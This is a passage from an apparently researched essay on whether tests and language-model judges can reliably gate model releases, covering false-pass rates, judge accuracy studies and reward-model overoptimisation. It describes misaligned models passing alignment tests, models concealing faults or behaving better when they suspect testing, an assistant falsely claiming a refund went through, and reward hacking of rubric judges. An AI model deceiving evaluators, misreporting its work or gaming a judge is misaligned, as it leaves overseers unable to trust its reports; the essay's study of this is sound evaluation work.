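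The other option is to run the test only after training, discard any model that fails, and start again with another random idea. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 produce aligned models, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 produce misaligned models, and 90 of those also pass. So half of the models that pass are aligned, which follows from the first two premises by Bayes' rule. The third premise doesn't matter here because nobody adjusts a failed model until it passes.

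MacDermott illustrates the point with two people, Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Their test is whether someone can translate "I want a million pounds". Alice asks passers-by, and the first person who can translate it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money.

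A 50% chance of an aligned model is much better than 10%, but it's hardly safe. Developers who keep trying until a version passes will need 5.6 attempts on average and will end up with a misaligned model half the time. If they stopped after one attempt, they would get a misaligned model 9% of the time, an aligned one 9% of the time, and no passing model the other 82%.

### Between a fresh draw and a training signal

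Most release processes are neither of these. A candidate fails, someone looks at why, and the next candidate is a revision of the last. Let b be the false-pass rate for whole models, the share of misaligned models that pass the test. If aligned models still make up 10% of candidates and still pass 90% of the time, then

chance that a passing model is aligned = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9b).

The 0.09 is the share of all candidates that are aligned and pass, and 0.9b is the share that are misaligned and pass. Revisions that make misaligned models better at passing raise b.

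| b | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average attempts per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.1 |

As b rises, models pass more easily, and a pass becomes weaker evidence of which kind a model is. At b = 0.9, both kinds pass equally often, so a pass provides no evidence either way.

Developers can't recognise this from the number of attempts alone. If about half of candidates start passing, b may have risen to 0.5, in which case a passing model has a 17% chance of being aligned. But the pass rate would be the same if b had stayed at 0.1 and the share of aligned candidates had risen to 55%, and then the chance would be 92%.

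How far b rises depends on how much information about the test carries over from each failure to the next candidate. With fresh draws, none carries over, so b stays at 0.1, though some bad candidates still pass by chance, as the earlier figures on repeated attempts showed.

Suppose an engineer at the support desk edits the assistant after reading a failed case in which it told a customer that a refund had gone through when it hadn't. Repairing the refund tool would raise the share of good candidates. Telling the assistant to stop mentioning refund status would raise b, because the case would pass the judge while the customer still had no refund. An engineer who understands the fault can choose between these edits, though a deadline may make the second more attractive.

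An automated prompt search has no such understanding unless someone builds it in. It keeps whatever wording the judge passes, and it can try hundreds of wordings in the time an engineer takes to try one. But it can only change the instructions, which limits the ways it can pass. Training by gradient descent adjusts all or many of the model's weights, each in the direction that raises the score. The third premise therefore applies most directly here, and b could plausibly reach 0.9.

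This order is a judgement about typical cases. Fifty rounds of edits by a team that studies every failure could put more optimization pressure on a judge than a short training run that keeps the model close to its starting point. A later section covers measurements of what training on a judge does.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists several responses to a detected fault that fall between discarding the model and penalising it. Developers can fix the flaw in the training environment that allowed cheating, or exclude the offending outputs from the training data. They can also have a judge describe the misbehaviour in general terms, turn the description into a principle, and train the model on that principle. The post argues that this method is less likely than a plain penalty to teach the model to hide what it does, but offers no experiment comparing the two.

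MacDermott's argument covers only discarding the whole model. Leaving out bad outputs and training on the rest is a form of training on the judge. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a version in which a separate reward model selected the outputs for further training. In models that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, misalignment fell in 15 of 20 runs, by a small average of half a percentage point. In models that tended to agree with whatever the user believes, the same procedure made the tendency worse, so the direction of the effect depended on the fault.

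### Ideas that fail together

The calculation treats each idea as a separate draw with a 10% chance of success. Commenters on MacDermott's post objected that alignment ideas may well succeed or fail together, because they come from people who read each other's work and because they run on similar models and data. MacDermott replied that the method matters only when some ideas work and others don't, but that even if alignment turns out to be easy, some ideas will probably fail and testing will still help.

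That reply is correct but incomplete, because correlation also changes the meaning of a pass that comes after many failures. If there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and half the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none do, the average success rate is still 10%, and the test is as accurate as before.

| First pass comes on attempt | Chance that the model is aligned |
|---|---|
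| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.6% |

Each failure is evidence that the developers are in the hard world, where every pass is a false one. If they keep trying until a model passes, the overall chance that it is aligned is 18%, which is well below 50% but better than the 10% they would get by deploying the first model untested. A limit on attempts is therefore worth having even when each attempt starts from scratch. A record of the failures is also worth having, because someone who sees only the model that passed can't tell whether it took one attempt or ten.

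### Low base rates

Aligned models may also be much rarer than one in ten, and tests may be much weaker. MacDermott accepts this and gives the example of a 1% base rate and a test that aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Discarding models that fail then raises the chance of alignment only to 2%. MacDermott mentions combining several independent tests as one remedy. In this example, a model would have to pass seven such tests to have a better than even chance of being aligned, and the tests would have to make unrelated errors, which is unlikely if they are seven prompts to the same judge.

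For an ordinary product, a competent team's edits probably improve the assistant more often than one time in a hundred. If half of them do, a candidate that passes a promotion gate with MacDermott's error rates is 90% likely to be a real improvement.

### Validation that guides the next attempt

MacDermott concedes that real validation isn't random resampling. Researchers look at how earlier ideas scored before choosing the next, and they usually want the highest possible score, not just a pass. But MacDermott argues that ordinary validation still involves a lot of trial and error, and that overfitting to a validation set has been a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data. The replications of image benchmarks described earlier support this, though they didn't involve a judge that wording can mislead.

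*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) modelled selection over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a test signal and a true value. Models that do better on a fixed test leave more descendants. In one version, 10% of the beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, with a good signal and a negative value, and by the end about 32% of beliefs were deceptive. The real increase is probably smaller, because the 32% counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, and a neutral cluster could have supplied some of those from the start.

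The results on random changes between generations are more relevant to revision. Under the strongest selection, such changes raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not rise with the score. With random changes, it averaged −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest. Eicher also tried altering the test as the population evolved. Making the test track true value increasingly closely reduced the deceptive share by about four percentage points. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs, without making the test track true value better, lowered true value. These simulations use abstract beliefs and no language model, so they show that selection and variation can produce the problem but not how large it would be for a real assistant.

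*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) represents developers' intentions as a large population of requirements, each with its own cases, measure of loss and acceptable limit. Developers train on some requirements and validate on others. The paper proves that a sample of fresh requirements can reveal how far success in training overstates success across the population. The theorem holds for any model, regardless of its complexity or how it was trained, provided that developers fix the model before the evaluation and draw the requirements afresh. Like the earlier bounds for reused suites, the guarantee no longer holds once the results influence the next version.

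The guarantee requires a lot of data. Under the simplest version of the theorem, estimating the overstatement to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 fresh requirements with ten cases each, plus the same number of cases for the training requirements. A margin of 0.1 is also coarse, because the loss is the square of the amount by which a model misses a limit. A model that missed every limit by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have a loss of only 0.09.

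### When training on a test may be better

A published response to MacDermott disputes the conclusion more directly. It starts from the same rule, written in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (s / b),

where s is the share of aligned models that pass. In the original example, odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by 0.9 / 0.1 give even odds. MacDermott's argument concentrates on what training does to the second factor. But training on a test can also change the first, by making aligned models more common, and then the comparison could go either way.

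If training on the test raised b to 0.5, training would still do better than discarding as long as it produced aligned models more than 36% of the time. At b = 0.9, where the test has become useless, it would have to produce them more than 50% of the time. The example doesn't rule out such an improvement. MacDermott's third premise makes it unlikely there, because training can more easily produce a misaligned model that passes than an aligned one, but with another test, becoming aligned could be the easier way to pass.

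The response suggests that this is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to deceive a simple test. If its early values persist as it becomes more capable, training on the test at that stage may shape them permanently, even if the model could later fool the same test easily. But a test can also favour misaligned models. For example, one that rewards models for admitting few mistakes could favour those that conceal them. If 50% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones pass such a test, a pass lowers the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to about 6%.

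Rejecting failed versions can also be expensive. With MacDermott's numbers, a developer who can afford three training runs gets a passing model only 45% of the time, and otherwise has to deploy a failed model or none. A support team that rewrites a prompt can discard fifty candidates for very little money, so cost is a much stronger objection when training large models than when changing prompts. For developers who can afford more runs, the response recommends using the test to identify bad training ideas and dropping them altogether. In the example of ideas that fail together, that information is worth more than any single pass. But an idea that reliably produces misaligned models the test can't recognise would look like one of the best.

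*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes the middle position of training on some tests and holding others back for evaluation. (CoT monitors read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning.) Holding a judge back gains little if it has the same blind spots as the training judge. There is some evidence that the approach can succeed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers develop training methods that improved models on several safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of alignment failure, the gains from the best methods carried over to a benchmark that the search had not used and to audits over several turns of conversation. For these failures, at least, optimizing for the tests did more than teach the models to pass them.

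### Testing the test on faulty models

All of these figures depend on s and b, and few teams know either. The false-pass rate, b, usually matters more. If 10% of models are aligned and s is 0.9, raising b from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the chance that a passing model is aligned from 67% to 17%. If b is 0.1, raising s from 0.5 to 1 increases that chance only from 36% to 53%.

One proposal for measuring the error rates borrows from mutation testing, in which programmers plant bugs in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Developers would train copies of a model to have particular faults, such as flattery or harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger, and count how many the test catches. They would also vary the strength of each fault, for example from flattery in 5% of conversations to 50%, to find the weakest form the test can detect. They would estimate s by testing unaltered models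 that they have good reason to trust.

Such an exercise needs a fair number of models. If 3 out of 30 faulty models pass, the best estimate of b is 0.1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.27. In MacDermott's example, the chance that a passing model is aligned would then be between 27% and 83%. If all 30 failed, the 95% upper limit on b would be just under 0.1, enough to support the original figure of 50%.

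*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes a small version of this check. Before using a judge that scored alignment from 0 to 100, the researchers tested it on one example known to be misaligned, which scored 0, and one known to be aligned, which scored 95. They then ran a published model with a known fault through the whole evaluation, and planned to stop if the judge found misalignment in fewer than 15% of its responses. The judge found it in 24% of them, and in none of 400 responses from the unaltered model. These checks would expose a judge that couldn't recognise obvious cases or that objected to harmless style, but they don't estimate how often it would miss subtle cases.

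Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. According to *AuditBench* (2026), models that freely confess their faults are trivial to detect and are poor stand-ins for concealed misalignment. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an automated auditor searched for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical questions. When the auditor could only converse with a model, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. Measuring detection on models that often mention their faults would therefore understate b for models that mention them less. MacDermott's second premise requires error rates for the models that the developers' own ideas produce, and models with planted faults are a different population.

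The same proposal includes a harder check, which tests the effect of optimisation pressure directly by training a model to pass the test while misbehaving on cases outside it. If this is easy, b is low only for models that nobody has tuned to pass, and a team that revises its candidates in response to failures should not rely on its measured value of b.

Even without such tuning, b can change from one version to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, was much more likely than its predecessor to say in its reasoning that it might be being tested, and Pan concludes that this made it appear better behaved in alignment evaluations. A false-pass rate measured on the earlier model would have been too low for the new one, even if Anthropic had only discarded failed versions.

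## When is a judge accurate enough to decide promotions?

Teams that check a judge before relying on it usually compare it with human graders on a sample of outputs and report one figure, such as how often they agree. The support desk's judge, which passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, agrees with the graders on 86% of the incumbent's answers. That figure depends heavily on how many of the answers are good. If 95% of the answers were good, a judge that passed everything would agree with the graders 95% of the time, even though its false-pass rate would be 100%.

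Reporting the true-pass and false-pass rates separately removes this problem. But because some questions are harder than others, a judge can still agree with people about which questions tend to get good answers without being able to tell a better answer from a worse one to the same question.

### Agreement about questions and agreement about answers

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four serious answers from Llama models of two sizes, and the data included a reference score between 0 and 1 for each answer. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept.

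The judge's task was best-of-n selection, which means picking the best of several answers to the same prompt. Landesberg measured success as the share of the possible gain that the judge recovered:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks).

Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

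To explain the gap, Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Only the deviations matter when choosing between answers to one prompt, and their correlation was 0.27. The overall correlation combines the two parts:

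overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × (correlation between prompt averages) + √(0.26 × 0.19) × (correlation within prompts).

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term is only 0.06, and the other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts. A judge that cannot rank answers to the same prompt could therefore still reach 0.41 overall. With the same agreement about prompts, a judge whose within-prompt deviations matched the reference perfectly would reach only about 0.63.

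Coarse scoring made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs that shared a prompt. The reference scores tied in only 16% of those pairs. In Landesberg's example, four answers have quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice among them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

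Easy comparisons can make a judge look more accurate than it is. The data also included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. When Landesberg added those answers to the analysis, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at ranking the serious answers. A team that checks its judge on obviously broken outputs could likewise overestimate its accuracy, because most candidates at a promotion gate differ only slightly from the incumbent.

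Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either. Landesberg adjusted them to fit the reference scores more closely while keeping their order. Across five judges, this raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged. A choice between answers depends only on the order of their scores, which the adjustment preserved.

The five judges differed widely on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

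| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower for every judge, but a strong judge still recovered most of the gain. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain takes a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and recovering three quarters takes about 0.76. These thresholds are rough, since by the same estimate a correlation of 0.17 should recover a quarter of the gain, but GPT-5 recovered less than a quarter with 0.27.

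The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so where the judge disagreed with them, the reference could have been wrong. A second test avoided this problem by using 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where every answer was either correct or incorrect. The judge still recovered only 30% of the possible gain. Its correlation with correctness was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. These two correlations were closer than in the first test because most of the variation was between answers to the same problem.

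### Scoring answers one at a time or in pairs

The high rate of ties suggests switching from pointwise judging, where the judge scores each answer separately, to pairwise judging, where it reads two answers side by side and picks the better one. When Landesberg tried both methods with GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs, pairwise judging cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. It gave a preference on nearly all of the 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed but whose pointwise scores were tied, and 78.5% of those preferences were right. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that didn't show up in its pointwise scores.

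This result is probably better than some gates would achieve, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs contained an ordinary answer and a deliberately unhelpful one. In a stricter test, the judge compared each of four answers with every other, which takes six comparisons per prompt. Recovery was lower than with pointwise scores, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The pairwise method also used at least twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is far above its 21.0% in the main study, so the levels from this small test are weak evidence, but the test does show that pairwise judging isn't always better.

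A comparative gate involves only two versions, so the test on pairs is closer to its situation. But pairwise judging produces a win rate against the incumbent, which a team can't compare with an absolute threshold such as 0.75. The team also learns little about how good the assistant has become from a long series of narrow wins.

Another way to reduce ties is to score each answer several times and average the scores. In a pilot on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so averaging often broke ties incorrectly.

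Teams can also send doubtful cases to a better source of labels, such as a human grader. Sending the prompts on which the top two scores were closest did hardly better than sending prompts at random. It worked better to ask the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score and send the prompts with the widest intervals. When Landesberg sent the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals, the gain over random choice was 26% of the largest gain possible. The intervals were too narrow, covering the reference score only 74% of the time, but their relative widths were still informative.

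### When overall agreement is enough

According to Landesberg, overall agreement is often appropriate for comparing whole models across many prompts. Such a comparison needs accurate averages, which a judge can produce even if it makes many mistakes on individual answers. A promotion gate usually makes this kind of comparison, because it has to pick the better version over the whole suite, not the better answer to each prompt.

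A high overall correlation doesn't prove that a judge can tell which version is better. When the candidate and the incumbent answer the same 200 cases, the difficulty of each case affects both scores equally. A judge that responded only to difficulty would give both versions the same average, however much better one of them was. The promotion decision therefore depends on how well the judge compares answers to the same case. A large suite helps by averaging many weak comparisons.

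Suppose the judge calls a tie on two thirds of cases and is right on 68% of the rest, which is close to GPT-5's performance in the main study. Suppose also that the candidate's answer is better than the incumbent's on 55% of cases and worse on 45%. With 200 cases, the judge picks a winner in about 67, and the candidate wins more of these than the incumbent about 62% of the time. With 2,000 cases, the candidate comes out ahead about 82% of the time. A perfect judge would put the candidate ahead about 91% of the time with only 200 cases.

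This averaging makes a weak judge more useful only if its errors don't favour one version. If they do, adding cases makes the judge favour that version more consistently. Suppose the two versions are equally good, but the judge favours the candidate's style and chooses the candidate's answer in 60% of the cases where it picks a winner. The candidate then comes out ahead about 95% of the time on 200 cases and almost always on 2,000.

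Overall agreement is therefore a reasonable check when the test suite is large, the versions differ clearly in quality, and the judge has the same error rates on both versions. To test the last condition, a team has to label both versions' answers to the same cases and calculate the judge's error rates for each version.

### A judge that has to solve the task

A judge may fail to distinguish good answers from bad because it doesn't know the right answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) modelled this problem mathematically in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. They studied a promotion loop in which an optimiser rewrites a "skill", a document of instructions for an agent whose weights stay fixed. Existing systems keep a rewrite only if it scores better with a verifier that has the correct answers. Chen and colleagues asked when a judge without those answers could replace the verifier.

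In this model, each question has k answers, one of them correct. The judge works out its own answer and passes the agent's answer only if the two match. The judge's competence, c, is the probability that its own answer is correct. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the k − 1 wrong answers, and its errors are unrelated to the agent's.

If the agent's answer is correct, the judge passes it whenever the judge also finds the correct answer. The true-pass rate is therefore

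s = c.

If the agent's answer is wrong, the judge passes it only by making the same mistake. The judge is wrong with probability 1 − c, and its wrong answer matches the agent's one time in k − 1, so the false-pass rate is

f = (1 − c) / (k − 1).

Chen and colleagues measure the judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones by the AUC, short for area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. For a pass/fail judge, the correct answer scores higher with probability s(1 − f), and the two answers tie with probability sf + (1 − s)(1 − f). Adding half the ties gives

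AUC = ½ × (1 + s − f).

Substituting the values of s and f gives

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

The AUC exceeds 0.50 only if the judge's accuracy, c, is greater than 1/k, the accuracy of guessing among k options. On questions with four options, a judge that is right 25% of the time has an AUC of 0.50. The AUC rises to 0.67 if the judge is right half the time and 0.93 if it is right 90% of the time. When answers are free text, two independent mistakes rarely match, so k is effectively unlimited and the AUC becomes (1 + c)/2.

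As shown earlier, s − f is also the number of points the pass rate gains for each extra point of true quality. At c = 1/k it is zero, so the expected pass rate wouldn't change even if the agent went from failing every question to answering all of them correctly.

Shared errors lower the AUC further. Let ρ be the probability that the judge arrives at the agent's answer when that answer is wrong. Then

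AUC = ½ × (1 + c − ρ).

With four options and c = 0.6, independent errors give ρ = 0.13 and an AUC of 0.73. If the judge made the same mistake as the agent on 40% of the questions the agent got wrong, the AUC would fall to 0.60. At 60%, the AUC would be 0.50 and the judge would be useless, even though its competence was far above the 25% expected from guessing. Shared mistakes are a concern when the judge and the agent are the same model or learned from much the same data. For this reason, Chen and colleagues treat c > 1/k as a necessary but not sufficient condition.

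The model covers tasks with one right answer and a judge that has no rubric or outside evidence. But checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A judge that can't do the agent's job may still notice that an answer has the wrong units, or look in the booking database to see whether a reservation exists. In such cases the model underestimates the judge's accuracy.

Differences in question difficulty complicate the measurement too. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the agent gets 90% of the easy ones right but only 30% of the hard ones. A judge that passes every answer to an easy question and fails every answer to a hard one, without reading any of them, would have an AUC of 0.81. Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing correct and wrong answers only within the same question, which gives this judge a score of exactly 0.50.

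### Recording the judge's scores before using them

To test the model, Chen and colleagues ran a real optimisation loop in which the verifier alone decided which rewrites to keep. The judge, a Claude Sonnet model, scored the same answers, but its scores did not affect those decisions. This arrangement, which they call a probe, shows how a judge would grade the candidates that the loop produces. If the judge had controlled the gate, it would have changed which candidates appeared and distorted the measurement.

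The probe covered three kinds of question. On research mathematics with five options, Sonnet solved 26.7% of the problems itself, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and its AUC within questions was 0.49, no better than chance. On factual questions with free-text answers, it solved 56.7%, and its AUC was 0.86 across all answers but 0.74 within questions. On graduate-level science questions with four options, it solved 62.6%, and its AUC was 0.74 across all answers. The agent had answered each science question only once, so a comparison within questions was impossible.

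The formula should give an upper limit on the AUC, because noise and shared errors both reduce it. The measured AUC stayed below that limit in four of five comparisons, which included a second judge, Claude Haiku. The exception was Haiku on the science questions, where the AUC was 0.79 and the predicted maximum was 0.69. Differences in difficulty may have inflated the measured value, or seeing the agent's reasoning may have helped Haiku reach answers it couldn't find alone. If reasoning helps in this way, a team that tests whether its judge can solve the tasks unaided may reject a usable judge.

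Four judges from other developers showed a similar pattern on mathematics and factual questions. Two of them solved 37% and 42% of the science questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but their AUCs were 0.48 and 0.47, no better than chance. A team that had checked only whether the judges could solve the questions would have approved both.

A published benchmark score is a poor substitute for measuring competence. Sonnet's accuracy on the science questions was 84.0% counting only the questions it finished, and 62.6% counting unfinished ones as failures. On a newer set of similar questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training, its accuracy was 54.7%. The probe used to measure competence can also be flawed. An early version showed the judge only the letter of the chosen option, not its text, which made the judge look worthless.

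Chen and colleagues then let judges control the gate. A judge passed their screen if the confidence interval for its AUC within questions lay above 0.5. They compared the judges with the verifier and with a gate that accepted rewrites at random. They ran each gate with three random seeds for factual questions and two for mathematics.

| Task | Gate | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Final score |
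|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Verifier | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.908 |
| Factual questions | Judge that passed the screen | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.825 |
| Factual questions | Judge that failed the screen | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.842 |
| Factual questions | Random | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.363 |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed the screen | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.238 |
| Mathematics | Random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.350 |

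The judge that passed the screen never accepted a rewrite that made the agent worse, while both judges that failed it did. But the passing judge also rejected many improvements, and the agent's final score was no better than with random acceptance. On mathematics, the failing judge did worse than random acceptance in both runs.

With two or three seeds per gate, these results are only suggestive. A judge that accepts a third of harmful rewrites would still accept none out of five about 13% of the time. Whether a judge passes the screen also depends on how much data the team collects. The judge that failed on factual questions had an estimated AUC of 0.62, and it might have passed with the same estimate from a larger sample. The experiment provides some evidence that a probe can identify judges likely to let regressions through, but none that passing the probe leads to a better agent.

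### Judging work without a right answer

Many teams use judges because their tasks have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgement by measuring whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

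The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. The other models' scores were all within the range that guessing could produce, and the lowest was about 41%.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. On 92 pairs, the standard error for random guessing is about 5.2 percentage points. If the study's 19 models had each guessed once per pair, the best would have scored about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. Each actual score was an average over two orderings of the proposals and two versions of the prompt, which should reduce the noise. Fable 5 also improved when it had more time to reason, from 48% to 60% when comparing pairs and from 46% to 58% when scoring proposals one at a time, so it may have some real ability. Comparing pairs gave it only a small advantage over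 scoring proposals individually.

None of the newer models in the study, including Claude Opus 5, matched Fable 5's score. A newer model therefore isn't necessarily a better judge of a particular kind of work.

Baig and colleagues identified two sources of error that could also affect a promotion gate. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, against the rubric's instructions. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. A support judge with the same bias might pass a reply that addresses every part of the customer's message but gets the refund policy wrong.

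The human labels were also uncertain. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues from the other discussion pair only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgements that the researchers made with strong confidence. If a team's own graders agree that rarely, a judge's low score may be due as much to the labels as to the judge, and the team should improve the labels before drawing conclusions. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might have changed both results.

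Models do much better on a related skill when experiments supply the feedback. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments for eight research problems while a separate agent wrote the code, and measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't conflict with the TASTE results, because the two test different skills, and a model that is very good at improving a result it can measure may still judge untried proposals poorly.

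### What a single accuracy check misses

These checks all measure a judge on outputs that already exist. The support desk's judge agrees with human graders on 86% of the incumbent's answers but would agree on only 72% of the more persuasive candidate's. The team would need new labels to notice the drop.

Landesberg's study does not cover repeated optimisation. Chen and colleagues measured their judges mainly on candidates that a verifier had selected. They leave open whether a judge that passes their screen would stay reliable under long optimisation, and they did too few runs with a judge selecting the candidates to settle the question.

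An average also gives little weight to rare errors, which may be the ones a search finds. Judges have sometimes given high marks to answers that contained no useful information. Suppose the phrase from the earlier example, which makes the judge pass anything, turns up in one ordinary answer in a thousand. A check on 500 labelled answers would miss the phrase about 61% of the time, and a single example would change the measured agreement by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if an optimiser finds the phrase and adds it to the prompt, every answer from the next candidate will contain it.

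## What happens when a model is trained against one judge?

Training a model against a judge leads it to produce new outputs that the judge scores highly, including some that the judge overrates. Several research groups have tracked this kind of training with a second, better judge whose scores were not used in the training. When the training judge was weak, both judges' scores usually rose at first. Later, the second judge's score levelled off or fell while the training judge's score kept rising.

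### How far optimisation goes before quality falls

Tracking the true score through a whole training run takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and measured how the gold score changed.

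The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest, leaving the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

They measured how far either method had moved from the starting model as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 4 answers gives d = 0.80, the best of 16 gives 1.35, and the best of 1,000 gives 2.43.

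In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α determines the early gain and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

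Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than the other method did for the same gain, so a safe distance for one is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead of against distance, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The shrinkage formula for noisy scores cannot produce such a peak, because under it expected quality always rises with the score. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimised answers become less and less like those the reward model learned from.

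Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. A larger language model gained less from optimisation and overshot by about the same amount. Many training recipes penalise distance from the starting model, but in these experiments the penalty only made the model stop earlier on the same curve. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

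The formula also suggests that renewing the judge would help. If a team divides training into k equal stretches and trains a new reward model on fresh human labels before each, the predicted gold score rises by β × d × ln k. The paper did not test this prediction, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first.

Later work supports the general shape more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, but that a simple quadratic in d fits about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data, which a team with a labelling budget would most want to know about.

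### A weak and a strong language-model judge

The gold model in those experiments was a stand-in, and the judges were reward models trained on one set of labels. A language-model judge with a written rubric is closer to what a promotion gate uses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria, such as listing at least three symptoms. The training judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the met criteria's share of the total weight.

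The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The training method, GRPO, makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. So if the judge mistakenly gives an answer credit that lifts it above the others, training reinforces that answer as strongly as if it had deserved the credit.

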